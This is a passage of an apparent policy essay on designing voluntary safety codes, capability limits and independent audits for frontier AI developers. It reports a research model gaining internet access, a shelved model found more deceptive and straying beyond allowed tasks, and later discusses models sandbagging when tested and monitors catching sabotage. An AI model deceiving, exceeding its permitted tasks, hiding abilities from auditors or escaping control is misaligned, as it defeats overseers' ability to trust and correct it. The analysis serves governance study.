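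Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. One of its reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as weakening before governments have built anything durable to replace it.

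A promise that depends on what others do can still have value. In the repeated games described earlier, companies cooperate because each will stop cooperating if the others do. But one company has to start, and all of them have to be able to see who is cooperating. By mid-2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all expressed support for the option of a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these statements applied only if several companies in several countries paused at the same time under terms they could verify, and no company committed to going first. Anthropic expects that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether its conditional promises apply.

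### The 2026 ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes the most detailed recent ratings of developers. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best. The overall score is the average across the six areas, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0. The earlier scores below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

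| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
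| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | F | F |

The reviewers found that the frameworks rarely contain measurable thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what test result would oblige a company to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can overrule the group that advises them on safety. No company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model would help people cause harm, and almost none had its safety tests independently reviewed. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after its staff had been using the model widely.

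These findings are more useful than the scores. Most of the score changes since December are too small to mean much, especially because the Institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on military use and serious incidents. The experts also chose their own weights for the indicators within each area.

The panel relied mainly on public documents, as Wang and colleagues did, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it could not verify what companies reported. Five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire, but xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The institute could not assess how well companies protect their model weights. One indicator tracks whether companies endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence, so a developer can lose credit for disagreeing about policy. The index measures how well a company performs by the panel's standards, which may differ from what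 the company promised. For instance, Z.ai broke its Seoul promise to publish a framework and Alibaba never made that promise, but both received a D- in that area.

### When OpenAI held back

The evidence for these ratings ends on 3 June 2026, so they don't reflect two unusually expensive decisions OpenAI made soon afterward. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). On 20 September, it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, according to its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

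During the second pause, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety work, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

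The August pause came a few weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and AI workers asked Washington to help with a slowdown, so fear of regulation is a plausible motive. OpenAI's written pledge to stop at a "critical" level of risk may also have contributed, by giving critics a standard to hold the company to.

Self-interest seems the most likely explanation for the September pause. OpenAI had already seen what a model could do once it escaped, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers. OpenAI also used the pause to fix the problem. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The Seoul commitments might also have required a pause, but only if the risk had passed a threshold OpenAI sets for itself.

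The shelved release is the most likely example of a code changing a developer's behavior, because OpenAI had a finished product to sell and gave its own standards as the reason for holding it back. But business customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions either, so a company with no safety policy might also have delayed it. Politics may also have contributed, since OpenAI was about to sign the White House Accord and a dangerous release would have been embarrassing.

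OpenAI made all three decisions apparently without waiting for its competitors to do the same, even though its policy allowed it to relax its requirements in some circumstances. A company may therefore hold back, to its own disadvantage, without a strict promise to do so. In each case, though, the danger was that OpenAI would lose control of its model, which would hurt OpenAI as well as other people. Responsible Care also seems to have worked best against harms that affected the companies themselves as well as others. A harder test would be a model that customers like and that follows instructions but could help a stranger make a weapon, when a competitor is about to release something better.

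## Choosing the members and wording the promises

The Seoul commitments had twenty signatories by the end of 2025, while the White House Accord has six. A designer's choice between a long list and a short one should depend largely on what the members will promise.

### A small club or an open one

Companies in a small club can watch one another more closely. A club of six has 15 pairs of members, and each company has five others to follow. A club of twenty has 190 pairs, and many companies will know little about one another's work.

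An open code is also more likely to admit companies that mainly want the reputation of being members. A small group can avoid this, but it leaves more companies free to do what the members have given up. This is a serious problem if the members promise to delay their most capable models, because one outsider of similar ability could take their customers and create the danger they were trying to avoid. It hardly matters if they only promise to warn one another about security flaws.

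A code that limits capability should therefore invite every company that can train a model near the frontier, and few others. Careless companies should be included because their conduct most needs to change. To keep a careless company from joining only for the good name, the members could admit it on probation. It would have the same duties as everyone else from the first day, but it could not advertise its membership until it had done the safety work and passed an outside audit.

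A small club may also influence outsiders by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, and this pressure probably works best for practices that cost companies little money. A company seems unlikely to delay a profitable model because it lost a few applicants.

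### The Frontier Model Forum

AI developers already have a small industry body for work on safety, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

The founders required each member to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to joint work. The first condition keeps membership small. The second is hard to apply because the founders attached no test score or audit to it.

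The Forum funds safety research and publishes guidance on testing, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) recommends a similar combination of joint testing, shared information and pooled resources. None of this requires members to give up much. The Forum's job has been to help companies work together, not to decide whether one of them has broken a promise.

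The Forum could still sensibly host a stricter code, since it has staff and its members are used to talking through it. Cartels with an industry association often lasted longer for similar reasons. But the member companies pay for the Forum, so it may be reluctant to rule against one of them, and a separate body should probably judge breaches.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

American AI companies and policymakers fear that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei would begin with companies in democratic countries and leave governments to negotiate with China. He thinks even an extra year or two spent making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk.

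Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland wants American companies to pause soon, partly to show China that they are serious, and then to seek an international deal. The disagreement is mostly about how long the safety research will take, which nobody knows. On either view, a purely American club can credibly promise to slow down for less time than its lead, but probably not for longer.

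Some promises, such as reporting accidents to rivals, are easier to extend to China because a company can keep them without falling behind. The White House has already taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and modify it, including by removing its safeguards. Developers can't recall a model after release. A promise from them to monitor customers or withdraw a dangerous model therefore means little, and the code's requirements for these developers would have to apply before release.

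Outsiders can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how well the base models behind 19 open-weight systems predicted text, leaving out only DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too big for the test machine. A code's members could use the same method to check whether a rival's open-weight model had passed a limit, even if the rival did not know about the code. They could not check models the rival had not released.

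### Waiting until named rivals have joined

A company may refuse to sign first because it fears its rivals won't follow. An entry-into-force rule deals with this by making the promises binding only once certain others have signed.

Such a rule can also discourage free riding. In the earlier example of ten developers, each company gained 7.5 if all ten held back, but a company that left gained 9 from the restraint of the others. If the code takes effect only when all ten join, a company that refuses gains nothing, because nobody holds back, so it does better to sign.

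But the other nine would each gain 6.5 by going ahead without the last company. If it expects them to drop the rule, it can refuse to join and still collect its 9. The rule works only if the members would really rather have no code than one without that company. This may well be true of a limit on capability, where a close rival could overtake everyone, but it is less likely for a promise to share information.

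Requiring too many named companies to sign before a code takes effect gives each of them a veto. The treaty banning nuclear test explosions cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and it had still not done so nearly three decades after it opened for signature in 1996. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer required eleven ratifications, from countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Only a very large consumer could have blocked it, and it took effect in 1989, less than two years after countries adopted it.

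An AI code could name the three or four companies whose absence would make its most demanding promise pointless, and put that promise into effect only after they had all signed. Easier duties, such as publishing safety measurements, could begin as soon as each member signed, so members would have a record of one another's conduct before they had to give anything up. A deadline would also help, because a named company that can delay forever may use its position to demand weaker terms.

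### One promise in three wordings

Suppose the members want to prevent their models from helping people make biological weapons. They could write the promise as an aspiration, a process standard or an outcome standard.

| Wording | What an auditor could check | How a company could comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| Aspiration: "We will work to prevent our models from helping anyone make a biological weapon." | Whether the company does any work on the problem | Fund one small project and announce it |
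| Process standard: "Before each release we will test the model for this danger, and our safety committee will review the results." | Test reports, dates and the committee's minutes | Choose an easy test, or review a bad result and release the model anyway |
| Outcome standard: "We will not release a model if an outside tester finds that it raises beginners' success in a simulated attack by more than 5 percentage points." | The result, the tester's methods, and whether the model tested is the model released | Pay for a trial too small to find anything, or improve the model after the test |

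The outcome standard uses a method from the Frontier Model Forum's technical report on capability assessments. Beginners try to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without. The difference in their success shows how much the model helps.

Even this wording has a loophole, because the trial may be too small to detect an increase that breaks the promise. Suppose 20% of beginners succeed without the model and 30% would succeed with it, which is twice the increase the promise allows. If the tester recruits only 50 people for each group, the trial has about a four in five chance of finding no statistically significant difference. The company could then announce that the trial found no significant increase.

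A better promise would allow a company to release a model only if the trial rules out an increase of more than 5 points. A small trial can't rule that out, so the company has a reason to pay for a big one. Big trials are expensive, because the tester would need several hundred people in each group even if the model gave no help. Members might reserve them for their most capable models and use cheaper tests for the rest.

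An outcome standard can be no better than the test used to check it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect of them. New dangers also appear before anyone has a test for them. A process standard can cover these dangers, provided that the reviewers can stop a release and someone outside the company can read the reasons for their decision.

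### The proposal to limit capability

The most ambitious promise under discussion in late 2026 is a limit on how capable models may become. Developers would agree not to pass this common limit until they had reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores on a measure that he thinks all developers could share. He acknowledged that the scores show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

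Eight days later Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They favour continuing to build smarter AI and think competition protects against concentrated power, but they want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that the first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set that first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

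The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. To measure perplexity, they give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For N words, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave every word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss. Lower is better for both measures.

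Perplexity has advantages as a limit. It is a number, so a company can't satisfy the promise with a well-written policy. Developers can track it during training, whereas most safety tests come later, when the company already has a finished product it wants to sell. An auditor could also apply the limit to models that a company uses only internally.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. A limit near today's level would therefore restrain OpenAI now, though it might have made little difference two years ago.

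### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

A limit on loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model to solve problems and carry out tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's index, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Such a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

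Kaplan's next objection is that a company could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any word containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

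A company could also use a trick that is harder to notice. It could train the better model above to give a harmless word that makes up 1% of the text a probability of one in a million instead of 1/2. The model's perplexity would rise only from 2 to 2.28, but the matching 0.13 rise in loss would hide about ten months of progress at OpenAI's recent pace, if OpenAI uses natural logarithms as researchers usually do.

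The third drawback is that companies might respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

### Whether the limit would still be worth having

Pachocki had already named some of these difficulties, including progress outside pretraining and the problem of comparing companies. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, which rivals can't see. Models also differ in how they divide text into pieces. If a model gives the sentence above the same total probability of 1/256 but divides it into eight pieces instead of four, its perplexity is 2 instead of 4, with no change in ability.

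The comparison problem looks solvable. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily prepare a shared set of texts. Ivanov adjusted for the way each model divides text, and got similar results with code, web pages and a mixture of other material. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the scores needn't be comparable between companies at first, because each company's own trend is already informative. Those trends are enough for monitoring, but a common limit would require comparable scores.

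The more serious objection to limiting pretraining is that models also improve in other ways. Ivanov found that among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. On those figures, a limit on pretraining could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models. If pretraining were limited, those companies would probably put more effort into other ways of improving their models. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers.

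Larsen and colleagues nevertheless favour the limit, since it would gain some time and give the industry a standard to improve. They would want auditors to read the training methods and data, and to give any model that looks suspicious extra training that might bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would remain unclear, since a company with good scientific reasons for changing what it trains its models to predict might raise their perplexity by accident.

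They also point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. A company that broke the code could then use a year's discoveries at once. In the repeated game, this means the profit from cheating, D, grows the longer the limit lasts, so members who could easily keep the promise in the first month might not keep it in the twelfth. Raising the limit in small steps would reduce this temptation, but only if safety work had advanced enough to justify each step. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on better pretraining methods, which seems much harder to check.

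Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives related figures, such as the share of AI research that AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. An auditor could probably check how computing power was used from the records of each job. The share of research done by AI is more open to argument, because a company has to decide how much credit to give an engineer who only approved the AI's plan.

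These measures can be gamed too, since a company that wants to stay under a limit has no reason to get the best performance out of its model. The strongest wording would set several limits and require a company to stop when it reaches any one of them. A company could then gain little by moving its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because any improvement would show up in the tests of finished models. To break the promise unnoticed, it would have to fool several different tests.

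The condition for lifting the limit needs the same care. If companies may continue once they can "monitor" their models adequately, even an exact limit depends on each company's judgment of its own monitoring. The code could instead require an outside tester to have the model attempt 200 acts of sabotage that the company has not seen in advance, and require the company's monitors to catch at least 190. These numbers are only illustrative, and choosing real ones would be difficult, partly because nobody knows which dangerous abilities will appear at which level of perplexity.

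### Why a conditional promise can be more believable

Companies will want an escape clause in any promise this expensive. Rivals may find a conditional promise easier to believe than an absolute one, though critics tend to see such clauses as loopholes.

In the starting case of the repeated game, a developer earned 10 each quarter while everyone complied and 4 in an open race. Suppose it earns only 1 if it holds back while its rivals race. If it keeps an absolute promise, it then earns 3 less each quarter than it would by racing, and its rivals can see that it would do better to drop the promise. Anthropic dropped its own promise before that situation had arisen. A conditional promise does not require a developer to hold back while its rivals race, so they have less reason to doubt it.

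The condition also gives rivals a reason to comply, because a company that will hold back whatever they do can't punish them for racing.

Developers already talk in these terms. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, quotes one leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. "Expecting" is weaker than promising, and the statement does not specify who decides what counts as verified. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted companies to be able to confirm that their rivals had stopped, so that none could secretly get ahead during a joint slowdown.

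### How escape clauses unravel

If each company judges its rivals for itself, honest mistakes can destroy the code. Suppose six members all comply, and each reviews the other five every quarter, for a total of 30 judgments. If each judgment has a 2% chance of wrongly finding a breach, and the mistakes are independent, there is a 45% chance every quarter that at least one member will believe it is free to relax its promise. A single outside panel with the same error rate would make only six judgments, reducing the chance to 11%.

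Real mistakes about breaches would not be independent, because the companies would often be looking at the same misleading evidence. A member that is tired of the promise also has a reason to find a breach, so its mistakes are unlikely to be random. Once it relaxes its own safeguards, the others can point to a real departure from the code and do the same, until nobody is keeping the promise even though everyone may have followed its wording.

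An escape clause should therefore require notice, evidence and an outside finding. It might read:

> A member may relax this promise only after an independent panel finds that another developer has passed the limit without the required safeguards. The member must notify the panel and all other members, and give the panel its evidence. The panel will publish its decision within 30 days, with any trade secrets removed. The member may relax its safeguards only as far as the panel considers necessary. The full promise applies again after 90 days unless the panel renews its finding.

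The panel would need different evidence for different rivals. It could ask a member for its training records, and it could download and test an open-weight model. If an outsider keeps its weights private, the panel might have to rely on the performance of released products. Requiring proof in that case would make the clause useless, so the panel might ask only whether a breach was more likely than not.

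The members also have to decide what happens if the panel misses its deadline. If the promise lapses, a company that wants to escape it will probably submit confusing evidence and wait. If the promise continues, an honest company could lose its lead because the panel is slow. It seems better for the promise to continue, with a panel small enough to decide quickly and experts already under contract.

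## Setting up monitoring

An independent panel can't rule on a suspected breach unless someone has collected the evidence. Members of a code therefore have to decide who inspects them, who picks and pays the inspectors, what the inspectors may see, how often they look and who reads the results. One bad choice can make the monitoring ineffective. For example, independent audits had no detectable effect on the chemical industry's emissions or accidents, probably because the auditors checked procedures rather than results.

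### Who inspects

Rival developers understand the technology best, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models. But a company may gain if its rival fails an inspection, and it could learn the rival's secrets while inspecting it.

Government inspectors don't depend on money from the companies they inspect, and they may know things about weapons that private testers don't. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has much less. Both have tested models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would still leave most audits to private organizations, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology. It would have governments set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors.

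Private evaluators are mostly small nonprofits. At the end of 2025, METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had no more than 20. Their role has grown quickly since then. Anthropic has started giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that OpenAI is also expanding such work, amid doubts about the evaluators' independence and the science of testing.

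Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some critics attack evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, and says that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. Friendships are hard to avoid in such a small field, but a code can prevent a company from dismissing its evaluator.

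### Who picks and pays the inspector

The six signatories of the White House Accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire external auditors, according to Stan. Each will choose its own auditors, which gives them the same reason to be lenient that forest certifiers have.

In other industries, auditors' independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories and charged them equally would get about 17% of its fees from each. A shared fund would avoid this problem, because no single company could take its money elsewhere.

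*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of such a fund in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to hire auditors to measure their pollution three times a year and report it to the regulator. Auditors could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid only about $480 for an audit, when the work at a typical textile factory should have cost about $800, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

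The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them by lot and changed the rules for those plants:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
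- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter received $700.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke. When the colleges took their own readings, only 41% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

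The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from better incentives rather than more honest firms.

Pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group explain part of the gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their highest readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions.

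An honest report put those plants at the greatest risk of punishment. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. When it was less than one and a half times the limit, the regulator did so less than 10% of the time. The experiment is strong evidence that changing how auditors are paid could make reports under an AI code more honest, but weaker evidence that honest reports alone would change what developers do, because the plants' reports went to a regulator that could penalize them.

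Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also expect the parts to work better together. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take a higher fee and do no more work, and repeat readings would help less if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. The researchers tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

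An AI audit is harder to repeat than a pollution reading. A second team can rerun a test on a saved copy of a model, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether managers take safety seriously. A bonus for accuracy therefore suits test results better than such judgments.

### Which auditors report more violations

In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits, only weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) cite this case in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, their study of what makes auditors report problems. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits of labour conditions in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company.

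Audits reported an average of 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the factory's customer did, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had inspected the factory before. Teams with at least one woman reported 6% to 7% more than all-male teams, and better-trained teams also reported more. Surprise visits turned up slightly more violations, but the difference could be due to chance.

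Nobody knows how many violations the factories really had. But Short and colleagues accounted for lasting differences between factories, so auditors probably differ in what they notice or choose to report. The effects are small compared with those in Gujarat, perhaps because a large auditing company has a reputation to protect. Even these smaller effects support rotating auditors, training them well and not letting the inspected company pay them directly.

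For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, business customers, a regulator's fund or an industry-wide levy could pay instead. They don't recommend one over the others because there is so little evidence. An insurer has a strong reason to want an accurate report, since it loses money if it underestimates the risk, but the members of a code can more easily set up a levy themselves.

### What the inspector may see

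As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to models as ordinary customers. A few had more access under confidential contracts, which companies could use to influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Evaluators rarely learned about models that companies used only internally or about how managers made safety decisions.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which tell readers how far they can trust an audit:

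| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can catch | What the auditor may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Typically a few weeks to test one system, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months of deeper access, with staff interviews and records of computing power | Carelessness and selective reporting of good results | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
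| 3 | Years of access to every model, process and decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring system itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous checks by several teams, including inspections of the computer hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

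In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable and level 2 would be achievable by mid-2026. Levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027, but only with heavy investment. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2, in the near term, for the leading companies.

Level 2 may be too little for a code that requires real sacrifices, because the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. Such an audit can catch a careless member, but not one that cheats in secret because it benefits from cheating. Level 1 might be enough for a promise to publish safety reports, while a limit on capability would probably need level 3. METR's employee-like access to Anthropic could go further than level 2 if its staff can open any record they ask for.

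Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit of one model can give a misleading picture of the company. Its engineers may use a more capable model that lacks the public chatbot's safeguards. The company can also relax a filter or give a model new tools after the audit. Auditors can catch some of these changes by recording a statistical fingerprint of the model they tested and checking it against the model customers use.

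Some promises need much less access than others:

| Promise | What outsiders can check | What requires inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety report with each model | Whether the report appeared on time | Whether the company left out bad results |
| Make released models refuse to help with weapons | How the models respond to dangerous requests | What the models could do without their safeguards |
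| Test every model for three months before release | Almost nothing | Dated test logs and interviews with the testers |
| Protect model weights | Little, unless a theft becomes public | Access records and the results of simulated break-ins |
| Keep all models below a limit on capability | The performance of released models | Models in training or internal use |
| Pause training | Almost nothing | Records of what every large group of chips is doing |

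Outsiders have the most trouble checking the promises that are hardest to keep, such as delaying a model or pausing its training. A code could start with promises about released products while its members arrange to give outsiders access to their internal work. Until that access exists, the code shouldn't depend on a promise to pause.

### How often to look

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company's work as often as its pace of change requires. Auditors might review the company's management once or twice a year, examine each major release or serious incident when it happens, and use software to watch for changes in the models customers use. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed.

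The detection lag gives members another reason to check often. If a company cheats the day after a quarterly check, the next check is three months away. If the panel and the other members then need another three months to confirm the breach and respond, the total lag is two quarters. That is the longest lag the code could survive in the earlier example where the contest might end at any time. With yearly checks, the lag could exceed a year.

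Even frequent checks can miss breaches. If each check has a 50% chance of finding a breach, and the chances are independent, two checks will miss one breach in four. Continuous records of computing power would help more than extra visits, because the auditor could review what happened between visits.

### Who reads the result

In Gujarat the audit reports went to a regulator that could act on them. Members of an AI code at least need to know whether the others are keeping their promises, and customers and employees can't respond to a breach they never hear about. But a full report might contain trade secrets or reveal weaknesses in a company's defences to an attacker.

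Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's executives and board, and sometimes to a regulator, and would publish a shorter version. The public version should explain what the auditor examined, what the company refused to show and how confident the auditor is. The company could correct factual errors before publication, but it should not control the conclusions.

Public reports should also reveal no more about a company's progress than they need to, because extra detail could make rivals race harder. If the code limits capability, the auditor could announce that a model is below the limit without publishing its score.

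### Whether voluntary monitoring is enough

*Beyond Training* examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use, and expresses doubt that voluntary governance can provide verification by itself. It rates the basic technology for fifteen of the methods as already in commercial production, but the ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates. An uncooperative company could lie about which model it is running or tamper with the evidence.

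The paper concedes that an industry consortium could do better. Its members would have to give up some control in advance, for example by signing contracts that prevent them from choosing or dismissing their auditors. The monitor could then be independent even though membership was voluntary, but a member could still quit.

### Secrets, security and scarce auditors

Companies have good reason to worry that auditors will leak trade secrets, especially if one auditor works for several of them. But companies in many industries already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers. An AI auditor's staff could work in the company's offices on monitored laptops, under contracts with penalties for leaks, with separate teams for rival companies. A waiting period before auditors could take jobs at a rival would also help.

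Inside access creates a security risk too, since every additional person who can reach a model's weights is someone a spy could bribe or hack. But auditors can run most tests without taking a copy of the model, either inside the company's systems or in a sealed computing environment that protects both the model and the test questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried the sealed environment, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and auditors may also improve security by finding weaknesses before thieves do.

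The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They think the field could grow fast enough to provide broad coverage at the lower levels, but not at the highest. A code with six members needs relatively few teams, and accounting and cybersecurity firms can do the parts that don't require AI expertise. Former employees of AI companies could help with narrow technical questions, but many own shares in their old employers and so shouldn't lead the audits.

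### Models that behave differently when tested

In Gujarat, plants knew when auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls just for that day. An AI model may be able to do something similar without its developer's help. If it recognizes a test, it might behave better than usual, or it might hide an ability that would trigger stricter safeguards, which researchers call sandbagging.

Monitoring works best when auditors use several kinds of evidence. They can compare a model's test results with records of its behavior in ordinary use, examine its internal activity, and give it extra training that may bring out hidden abilities. They can also keep their test questions secret and add unusual marker text to them, which would help auditors detect later whether the company had trained a model on the questions.

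None of this can prove that a model has no hidden abilities. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is a serious problem for promises that depend on a test score, but less so for promises about what the company does. Hidden abilities don't prevent an auditor from finding out whether the company ran its tests, how long they took and who approved the release.

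### A specimen monitoring plan

A code with six members could adopt rules like these:

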